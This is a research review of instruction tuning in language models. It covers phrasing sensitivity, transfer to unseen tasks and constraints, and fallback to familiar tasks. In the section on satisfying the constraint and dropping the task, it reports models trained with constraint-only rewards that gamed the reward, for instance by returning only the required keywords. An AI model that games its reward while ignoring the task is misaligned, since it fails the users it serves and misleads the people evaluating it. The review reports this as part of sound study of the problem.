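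Gu and colleagues also collected true paraphrases, with four human-written instructions for each of 23 unseen tasks. The paraphrases changed the scores unpredictably, and worked examples reduced the effect. Without examples, models trained on paragraph-long definitions did poorly on short prompts such as "translate from English to French", which are easier for a person to read but were less like the models' training data.

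Sun and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they added examples to their own tests. Accuracy and robustness improved slightly for most models and tasks, but the results now varied with the choice of examples, so a user who adds them may just come to depend on picking good ones.

### Sentence structure as a cue

A new arrangement of familiar words may affect a model's answer because the model has learned to associate certain sentence patterns with certain topics. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe such a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If geography questions in the tuning data usually have this form, the form becomes a clue that the answer is a country. In their example, the model still answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

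To test this, Shaib and colleagues took facts from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern and kept the wording vague, so that a place might have "a fundamental association with" its country. They then fine-tuned instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples and varied the sentences. The table gives the proportion of correct completions.

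| Sentence at test time | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same pattern, synonyms | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Same pattern, antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same pattern, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Pattern from another kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Replacing words with synonyms barely changed the models' scores, but changing the sentence structure lowered them. A paraphrase lowered the smallest model's score by 40 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's by 17 and the largest model's by 10. Using a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact lowered all three scores by at least 41 points, even though the sentence still expressed only a vague connection. Antonyms made almost no difference, which suggests that the models' answers depended little on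 what the sentence said about the connection.

The pattern alone is not enough to explain the results, since the row with random words shows that nonsense in the right pattern mostly failed. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore an extreme case. Shaib and colleagues also built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, so the experiment shows that small models *can* learn this shortcut, but not that ordinary instruction tuning teaches it.

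They also looked for the shortcut in ordinary tuning, using OLMo-2-7B and templates from its own tuning data. They sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. On judging the sentiment of tweets, synonym versions scored 0.85 for the templates it had answered correctly and 0.48 for the others, but any other reason for a template being difficult would have produced a gap as well. Within the better group, versions with random words scored only 0.15, which doesn't look like heavy reliance on structure.

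### Ways to measure the effect

Comparing training instructions with new ones requires access to the tuning data, which many developers do not release. Sun and colleagues had to leave out Llama 2's chat models for this reason. Later studies mostly compare phrasings with each other. The simplest measure is the phrasing gap, which is a model's score with the best phrasing of a task minus its score with the worst. The gap depends only on those two phrasings and tends to grow as researchers try more of them.

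Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses the standard deviation, which takes every phrasing into account:

S = √( Σ (A_k − Ā)² / (K − 1) ),

where Ā is the average score. If all phrasings give the same score, S is zero.

Even when S is zero, a model can give different answers under different phrasings. If it judges 100 film reviews with two phrasings and gets 80 right each time, both S and the phrasing gap are zero. But if the 20 mistakes under one phrasing fall on different reviews from the 20 under the other, the model gets only 60 reviews right both times. To detect this, a researcher has to count the inputs that the model gets right under every phrasing.

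People choosing between models may care more about whether the ranking stays the same when the phrasing changes. Spearman's rank correlation measures this, ranging from 1 when two phrasings put the models in the same order to −1 when the orders are opposite. With only four models it is coarse, because swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

### Model size and ordinary fine-tuning

Choi used the standard deviation to evaluate Qwen3 models that were already instruction-tuned. Each model was given a search query and a passage and had to label the passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". For each query, Choi ranked 100 candidate passages by how much more probable "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant" under the model. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant passages are ranked at the top. Ten evaluation instructions asked for the same judgement and ranged from a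 single question to a short paragraph.

Choi then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using a single instruction in each run. One set of runs used a short instruction, and another used one with a detailed definition of relevance. None of the ten evaluation instructions matched the training instruction word for word.

| Qwen3 model | Average score before | Phrasing gap before | S before | S after, short instruction | S after, detailed instruction |
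|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model was about seven times as sensitive to the wording of an instruction as the largest. The smallest model scored 0.48 with one instruction and 0.20 with another, so a change in wording could cut its score by more than half.

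Fine-tuning on a single phrasing reduced S by 54–71% in the two smaller models, even though seeing only one wording could have made them dependent on it. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on its worst instruction rose from 0.20 to 0.48 after training with the short instruction. Learning the task seems to have made the exact wording of the request matter less. Choi measured this only on the task used for fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the model handles rewordings of other tasks any better.

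For the 8-billion-parameter model, the spread S fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the detailed one. Neither change was statistically reliable alone, but the difference between them was (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). With the detailed instruction, the average score still rose from 0.71 to 0.73. The spread grew mainly because scores improved on most phrasings but fell slightly on the single-question one. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

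Sensitivity fell with model size in Choi's study, while Sun and colleagues found a constant gap in Flan-T5. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Sun and colleagues measured the advantage of training instructions over new ones, and Choi measured the variation among new ones. The models are also of different generations, and Choi's evidence on size comes from one task. Still, the OLMo 2 models lost less from paraphrases as they grew, which makes it more likely that size helps with rewording in some settings.

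### Failures of the model and of the scoring

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, made an even smaller change to the instruction. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the MMLU questions with options labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and told the models to reply with only the label. On average, models scored 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

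A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 64.4% when the answer options were labelled with numbers but 0.03% when they were labelled with letters. The model could clearly answer many of the questions, and guessing among four letters would have scored 25%. Its score with letters was so low because only an exact match with the label counted as correct. A reply of "A. Bladder" would count as wrong even if A was the right option. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not have this problem and scored between 68% and 71% with all three kinds of label.

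This is a failure if the answer goes to a program that accepts only a single letter, but a person reading it would hardly notice. In either case, a 30-point drop in the score doesn't mean that the model has become 30 points worse at answering the questions.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the published evidence on phrasing has this weakness. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They first scored multiple-choice questions with a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. This method can give a wrong score if a template leads the model to start its answer with other words, such as "The answer is". They then let the models write freely and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the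 correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and average accuracy was 0.90. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judging model gave nearly the same results. For mathematics problems, where the scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions, sensitivity was low under both the ordinary method and the judge.

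This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create most of an apparent phrasing effect, but some of the effect remains with better scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, the rank correlation among the open models reached only 0.50 with the judge. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. They gave the same verdict (right or wrong) across all 12 templates for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. The model may have been guessing on many of the hard questions, so any small change could flip the answer.

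Choi tested the objection on a second task, judging whether a product matches a shopping query, and got labels from the same Qwen3-8B models in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote its answer and Choi used a simple rule to extract the label. In forced choice, Choi took the label to which the model assigned the higher probability of the two.

| Standard deviation over ten instructions | Free generation | Forced choice |
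|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0121 | 0.0136 |
| After fine-tuning on one instruction | 0.0141 | 0.0119 |
| After fine-tuning on another | 0.0171 | 0.0138 |

The model appears more sensitive after fine-tuning when tested with free generation, but not with forced choice. Badly formatted answers can't explain this disagreement, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. The disagreement is also the reverse of Hua and colleagues' main result, in which comparing probabilities exaggerated sensitivity, so switching to free generation won't always lower measured sensitivity. However, the differences here are at most half a percentage point of accuracy, and some could easily be noise.

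Hua and colleagues tested newer models and did not rescore Flan-T5, Alpaca or T0, so it is unclear how much of those models' losses on the students' instructions came from scoring. The 15.7-point drop in Alpaca-7B is the most suspect, because a model that answers in an unexpected format can lose that much without getting worse at the task. The smaller Flan-T5 losses could also be partly an artefact of scoring. The OLMo 2 results are harder to explain this way, since synonyms and paraphrases called for the same completion and only the paraphrases did much harm.

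### Getting every version right

A model's average score over phrasings can be high even when rewording a request has a fair chance of producing a worse answer. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure called reliable@k, which scores a group of k related prompts 1 if all k responses pass and 0 otherwise. The paper applies it to IFEval, a benchmark of requests whose requirements a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. This avoids most of the trouble with option labels, because the program checks for the required property instead of matching a fixed answer.

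One study made a group of ten related prompts for each of 541 test cases and tested 46 models on them. The share of groups in which a model passed every prompt was lower than its accuracy on the original prompts, by 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most reliable model tested.

Part of the drop in Dong and colleagues' test comes from changes in what the prompts ask for. Some prompts only reword the request, but others add a requirement or change one, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". In a preliminary test, even changing a limit from 600 to 610 words could make Qwen3-8B fail many cases it had passed.

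Passing all ten versions of a prompt is also a strict requirement. If GPT-5 passed each version independently at its IFEval accuracy of 95.9%, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. It actually did so about 78% of the time, so its failures must be concentrated in certain requests. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy only partly predicted this kind of reliability. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th when every version had to pass.

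## Unseen tasks, and when instruction tuning helps or harms small models

Rewording a request leaves the task unchanged, so a model can still use what it learned about that task in training. If the task is new, the model can rely only on its general skill at following instructions and what it knew from pretraining. Evidence in 2021 suggested that instruction tuning taught this general skill only to very large models and made small ones worse at new tasks.

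### The 2021 reversal

Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. They then tested the models on three kinds of task kept out of training: inference between sentences, factual questions answered from memory, and common-sense reasoning. Tuning raised the average score on these held-out tasks for the two largest models but lowered it for the three smaller ones.

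Wei and colleagues suggested that the cause might be capacity, meaning how much a model can store in its parameters. Learning 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity and leave it worse at everything else, while a large model would have room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, training a small model on more tasks should make it worse at tasks outside the training data, and collecting more varied data would be a bad way to improve small models.

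The choice of test tasks may have made tuning look somewhat worse at every size. Many common-sense tests ask for the right ending to a sentence or story, which is close to what a model does in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. Tuning helped even the 137-billion-parameter model on only three of seven such tasks. But the choice of tasks can't explain why the effect changed direction somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

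### Small models that improved

Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Methods for Zero-shot Transfer in Small Language Models*, studied much smaller models. BART-Base has 139 million parameters and BART-Large has 406 million. BART0++ is BART-Large after general training on a wide range of tasks. The researchers trained each model on 40 dialogue tasks and tested it on six others, using three different splits. The table shows the relative change in average scores on the held-out tasks.

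| Training step | Model | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training on many tasks | BART-Large | +57% | +5% |
| Training on dialogue tasks | BART-Base | +42% | +12% |
| Training on dialogue tasks | BART-Large | +80% | +29% |
| Training on dialogue tasks | BART0++ | +38% | +25% |
| Adding instructions to the dialogue training | BART-Base | −1% | +3% |
| Adding instructions to the dialogue training | BART-Large | +4% | −2% |
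| Adding instructions to the dialogue training | BART0++ | 0% | +5% |

On average, general training improved scores by 31%, dialogue training by 37.6%, and instructions by about 2%. The 2% is the gain from adding an instruction to a prompt that already described the task. Even the prompts without instructions ended with an answer template, a piece of text that states the task and leaves a gap for the answer. The small gain therefore doesn't show that instruction tuning is nearly useless for small models.

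The general training also used natural-language templates from the same collection as T0's, which makes it instruction tuning by Wei and colleagues' definition. The 31% is therefore the better figure to compare with their result, and it shows the opposite effect in a much smaller model.

The comparison overstates the benefit of tuning, though, because BART's pretraining consists of repairing damaged text, so almost any practice at answering prompts was likely to help it. Wei and colleagues gave their untuned model a better chance of doing well by using prompts designed for GPT-3, an earlier model without instruction tuning, in their main results. Albalak and colleagues also found some evidence that capacity matters. The two BART sizes scored about the same before tuning, but dialogue training added 13.3 points to the larger model's average and only 6.5 to the smaller one's.

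The effect of instructions also varies widely with their wording. When BART-Base had to choose the right reply in a conversation, its accuracy ranged from 27% to 63% depending on the instruction. The three worst instructions all mentioned a special mask symbol, which appeared in only two of the 46 tasks.

### More tasks, better transfer

Longpre, Hou and colleagues came closer to testing the capacity explanation directly in *The Flan Collection* (2023). They tuned T5 models of five sizes, from T5-Small (about 80 million parameters) to T5-XXL (11 billion), on random sets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. They tested the models on MMLU, which was not in the training data, and on eight tasks that were in every training set.

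Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised MMLU scores by about the same amount. Only T5-Small peaked before the full set of 1,836 tasks. T5-Base, with roughly 250 million parameters, was still improving at that point, which suggests that 40 tasks would not use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is about 30 times larger.

Scores on the eight *trained* tasks instead peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell. Larger models peaked later and fell less. This looks like competition for limited capacity, although each task may also have received a smaller share of the training as the set grew. But performance fell on familiar tasks and kept improving on new ones, which is the opposite of what Wei and colleagues proposed.

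The content of the training data also mattered a great deal. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 41.4 on MMLU after tuning on Wei and colleagues' original collection and 50.3 after tuning on the new one. It scored only 41.7 when reversed tasks, such as writing the question that fits an answer, were removed from the new collection. Training on a mixture of prompts with and without worked examples improved performance on both kinds, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a small model to face a trade-off between them.

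The curves show that tuning on more tasks is better than tuning on few, but they don't show whether tuning is better than no tuning, because the smallest training set had eight tasks. Tuning is unlikely to have harmed the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.3 when guessing would give 25.

These results show that instruction tuning does not always harm models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. They are still consistent with a weaker version of the capacity explanation, in which very small models benefit less and lose some skill on trained tasks as the training data grows. The cause of the original reversal is still unclear. The later studies used different tasks and baselines, and models with a separate encoder that reads the whole prompt first. The encoder can't fully explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B doesn't have one and still handled general requests better after Hewitt and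 colleagues tuned it only on poems. The narrower training data seems the most likely cause, but none of these studies changed one factor at a time at the sizes where Wei and colleagues saw harm.

### The smallest models

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, asked how far a model can shrink if its world is simple enough. They trained models from scratch on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. In a version called TinyStories-Instruct, a random selection from four types of instruction comes before each story:

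- words that the story must include
- a sentence that must appear in it
- features such as dialogue or a bad ending
- a short summary of the plot

One experiment tested an unseen combination of instructions by removing every training example that had both a summary and a list of required words. A model with 33 million parameters still saw summaries and word lists in separate examples, either alone or with the other two instruction types. After training, it wrote a story that followed a summary and used the required words.

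This is encouraging, but Eldan and Li printed only one example and gave no success rate. They also didn't report how often a model given only the summary would have used those words anyway. The test was easier than an entirely new task, since each part was familiar and always came with the same label, such as "Summary:" or "Words:".

Their broader tests used the ordinary dataset and 50 new sets of instructions, with GPT-4 grading how well each story followed them. Depth mattered more than width. A model with one wide layer (1,024 numbers per token) scored 6.1 out of 10, while one with twelve narrow layers (128 numbers) scored 6.9. At width 768, adding a second layer raised the instruction score from 5.8 to 8.0 but the plot score only from 6.4 to 7.3. Eldan and Li suggest that following instructions relies heavily on attention across the whole text, which a single layer provides only once.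 Total parameter count may therefore be a poor predictor of how well models this small follow instructions.

TinyStories models are trained on a large amount of simplified text. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, instead limits the amount of training text. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained models of 100 and 140 million parameters under a BabyLM limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by the age of ten. They then tuned the models on telephone conversations, on questions and answers about simple encyclopedia articles, or on both.

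After further fine-tuning on standard language tasks, on every task at least one instruction-tuned version beat the model without instruction tuning. The gains were small, and no version won consistently. Because several versions were compared, one would often beat the untuned model by chance. Instruction tuning on the two datasets one after the other gave steadier results than mixing them.

Without further fine-tuning, there was no clear trend for or against instruction tuning. Capone and colleagues suspect that it pushed such small models towards conversation and factual answers and so weakened their general language ability, which resembles the capacity explanation. But these tests mostly compared the probabilities that a model gave to sentences or words, for example to check whether it gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability. The prompts contained no instructions,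 so the results provide very little evidence about whether the models had learned to follow them.

### Unseen conditions on the answer

People often add a condition to a familiar task, such as asking for a summary in under 50 words. Researchers call these conditions output constraints. A new constraint makes the task slightly different because it changes which responses are correct. A program can often check whether a response meets the constraint.

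IFEval, the benchmark that Dong and colleagues extended, has only 25 types of constraint, and some models with 2 billion parameters already score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that many models have overfitted to these types. They point out that developers often create training data aimed at the benchmark, and that the technical report for Nemotron-4, a large model, describes using IFEval's own constraint types.

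The new benchmark IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, such as writing every fifth word in French, which most people would find hard even if they understood the request perfectly. The drop from IFEval to IFBench therefore does not by itself prove overfitting. A training experiment gives cleaner evidence. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than a model trained on the tested range, so even a new number in a familiar constraint can lower performance. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked at least as well as training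 on exactly those values.

### Training on more constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 new constraints for training, separate from the 58 in the test. They attached them, along with IFEval's, to ordinary requests and trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards. In their method, called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in most of their runs. A program gives response *j* a reward R_j that depends on which constraints it satisfies, and the training algorithm computes

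A_j = (R_j − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive A_j more likely and those with a negative A_j less likely. The main experiments started from Tülu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The table also includes scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
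|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after ordinary instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| The same after training on preferred answers | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same after adding constraint rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint rewards plus a quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only, constraint rewards | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Training with constraint rewards raised the IFBench score by 19 points, although none of the 58 test constraints appeared in training. This is real transfer, but to fairly similar constraints, because the researchers designed the training constraints to teach skills that the test constraints also use, such as counting and copying.

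Training on requests with up to five or six constraints improved both IFEval and IFBench scores, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues combined all 29 new constraints with 5 to 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with the full set, while IFBench scores changed less. They conclude that a larger variety of constraints helps generalisation, which is plausible. But every run included the 29 new types, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when variety increases from a low level.

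Another comparison used the same prompts to train models with GRPO and with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench, which tests new ones.

The starting model also mattered. After constraint training, the pretrained versions of three model families scored 2 to 10 points higher on IFBench than the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier instruction tuning may have made the instruction-tuned versions less flexible, but the pretrained ones also used a prompt format that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and had room for much longer responses, which alone might explain the difference.

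### Satisfying the constraint and dropping the task

A program that checks only the constraints gives full reward to a response that satisfies them, even if it ignores the question. One trained model, given a maths problem about a flower shop and several constraints, responded with only the required keywords, repeated in bold type. Tülu's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, which shows that the damage was not limited to a few odd responses.

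Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second reward for general quality. They describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6 to 30, erasing about three-quarters of the original gain. The run with both rewards may have been shorter, so the loss due to the second reward could be smaller.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the constraint training on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and tested it more widely. They compared it with training on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, in which the model has to write documents that follow a given outline. Most of the reward in LIFT-Train depends on whether each section has the right content and meets its own constraints. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, the last two benchmarks in the table, use more complex instructions written by people.

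| Benchmark | Before training | IFBench's training constraints | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (documents) | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFBench's constraints improved the IFBench score by 16 points but slightly lowered the scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. Meanwhile, the median response to validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some responses contained only the words the constraints required.

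LIFT-Train avoided this collapse, and Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that it improved scores on every benchmark. But on documents unlike those used in training, the improvements were only 0.3 to 1.1 points, which could easily be noise. Rewarding content seems to keep the model on task, but in this experiment it did little to help the model generalise more widely.

### Gains without overfitting?

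*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) trains small models to reason about complicated instructions before they answer. Simply telling Qwen2.5-1.5B to think first lowered its average score on seven instruction-following benchmarks from 50.6 to 38.8, apparently because the model just paraphrased the request. The training therefore combines maths problems with varied constraints, and skips examples on which the model's reasoning never leads to a better answer. This raised the average to 62.4.

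The paper also reports better IFBench scores and concludes that the method does not overfit to IFEval. The scores support this only weakly.

| Model and training | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning | 45.3 | 44.9 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 72.8 | 70.1 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 36.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
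| Qwen2.5-1.5B, imitating good answers | 45.3 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

IFEval scores fell slightly for the first two models, so there was no gain that overfitting could explain. The smallest Qwen model's 2-point gain on IFBench is only about six more prompts out of 300. The DeepSeek model, which could already reason step by step, gained 22 points on IFEval but less than 3 on IFBench. The gap is even wider with imitation training. Equal gains would be unlikely because IFBench is harder, but these results look more like the overfitting that Pyatkin and colleagues describe than an exception to it.

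Newer small models do much better on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026) reports an average of 52.7% on IFBench and 92.0% on IFEval for a Tülu 3 8B model trained in stages. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B lists IFBench scores of 59.2 for that model, 64.5 for the 9-billion-parameter version and 69.0 for OpenAI's far larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. IFEval no longer separates these three models, which all score between 88.9 and 91.5 on it, with the largest scoring lowest.

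Some of this progress probably reflects better handling of unfamiliar constraints. But IFBench's constraints and training set have been public since 2025, so developers can train on similar material. A high score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it would have been when the benchmark came out.

### New questions about the same conversations

In IFBench, both the request and the constraint are new. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, kept the source material the same and changed the question. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or know. The training data came from up to three sets of questions, with 900 examples from each. One set, FANToM, uses conversations that people join and leave, so some participants miss important facts.

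Training the model on FANToM's two-option questions about beliefs raised its accuracy on such questions from 27% to 91.5%. When asked to list everyone in the conversation who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, the trained model was 40.9% accurate, slightly below the 43.0% it achieved before this training when told to reason step by step. On OpenToM, a separate set of stories and questions, none of the seven combinations of training data made a significant difference.

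Lists are harder than two-option questions because they require several judgements, but a model that had learned to keep track of who knew what should have improved on them at least a little. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, and the untrained model chose the wrong option more often than that. Learning to reverse this preference could explain much of the original gain.

The results on another dataset, HiToM, were stranger. Its stories come from fixed templates, and its questions involve different levels of nested beliefs. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks an object is, and a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

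| Training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step prompt) | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Orders one to three | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

The model trained on the first three orders scored highest on the fourth, at 94.2%, though it had never seen fourth-order questions and they should be the hardest. Training only on fourth-order questions cut its accuracy on the simplest ones by almost half. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned a pattern in the templates that predicts the answer more reliably in complicated stories. Simply treating fourth-order questions as a held-out task would have made the 94.2% look like excellent generalisation.

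## Falling back on the familiar task

A model that doesn't follow an unfamiliar instruction often performs the task from its training that the input resembles. A sentiment classifier asked "Is this film review negative?" may answer "yes" to a glowing review, because "yes" was the answer to glowing reviews in training.

### Why training allows it

If every training example has the same instruction, a model can ignore it without increasing its loss. This is still true with several instructions if each kind of input always comes with the same one. For example, the model can classify anything that looks like a film review and summarise anything that looks like a news article, computing p(*y* | *x*) instead of p(*y* | *i*, *x*).

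Information theory puts an upper limit on what the instruction is worth. Without it, the lowest average loss a model can reach is the conditional entropy H(*y* | *x*), which measures how uncertain the response still is to someone who knows the input. With the instruction, the lowest loss is H(*y* | *i*, *x*). The difference between them is

H(*y* | *x*) − H(*y* | *i*, *x*) = H(*i* | *x*) − H(*i* | *x*, *y*) ≤ H(*i* | *x*).

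The two differences are equal because both measure the information that the instruction and the response share, given the input. The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction can't be negative. If the input determines the instruction, H(*i* | *x*) is zero, and reading the instruction can't lower the loss. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain failures in robots, where the input is a camera image and the response is a movement.

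A few exceptions in the data barely change the result. Suppose that 1% of the film reviews come with a reversed question and that every review is clearly positive or negative. A model that ignores the question does best by giving the usual answer a probability of 0.99, and its average loss is

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056,

compared with zero for a model that reads the question. If half the questions were reversed, ignoring them would cost ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about twelve times as much.

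The bound shows that training on this data doesn't reward the model for depending on the instruction. Lian and colleagues say it prevents the model from learning to do so, which is a little too strong, because a pretrained model already connects "negative" with bad reviews and may keep using that knowledge after tuning. Only experiments can show how often small models fall back on the familiar task.

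### Asking for the wrong answer

The most direct measurement comes from *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. Farajidizaji and Raina gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters the same inputs with a normal instruction and with a changed one. The changed instruction asked for a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, the opposite label on sentiment classification, and twice the correct answer on arithmetic problems. The tests used three datasets per task and three wordings of each instruction.

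Their instruction-following failure rate is

P(standard answer under the changed instruction | standard answer correct under the normal one).

For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the normal instruction. When told to choose wrong options, it still chooses the right one for 72 of those 80, so its failure rate is 72/80 = 90%. A weaker model that gets 20 questions right and repeats 18 of those answers when told to choose wrong options also has a failure rate of 90%. If neither model gives any other right answers, counting right answers under the changed instruction would give 72% and 18%, making the weaker model look much better at following the instruction.

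The table shows the failure rates (%) on six of the nine datasets, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
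| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest model answered 70% of the RACE-Middle questions correctly under the normal instruction, but it almost never stopped doing the task when told to. The largest model nearly always stopped. The improvement with size is uneven, though. The 2-billion-parameter model failed more often than the smallest one on all three multiple-choice datasets. On MultiArith, the largest model failed more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter one, although it solved 97% of the problems when asked normally.

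Some of the averages also combine very different results for different wordings. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the standard deviation across the three wordings was 47 points, so the model must have nearly always followed one wording and usually failed to follow at least one other.

The scoring method may have understated how well the models follow instructions. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' step-by-step thinking and compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels as the first token of the response. This avoids problems with badly formatted answers, but it requires a model to find the right label and reverse it in a single step, even if it would otherwise have done one and then the other.

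Low failure rates also call for caution, because a model can avoid a counted failure without following the instruction. Choosing among four options at random would give a failure rate of 25%, almost exactly the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on RACE-Middle. That model got 93% of the questions right under the normal instruction, so it was probably obeying on most questions rather than guessing. In arithmetic, only the original answer counts as a failure, so any other number avoids one even if it isn't twice that answer.

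The smallest model solved about 16 of MultiArith's 180 problems under the normal instruction, so its rate of 60.7% is very imprecise. Strangely, it gave the correct undoubled answer more often when told to double the answer (14.8%) than under the normal instruction (8.7%). All five models also come from one family, and models from other families may start to follow such instructions at a different size.

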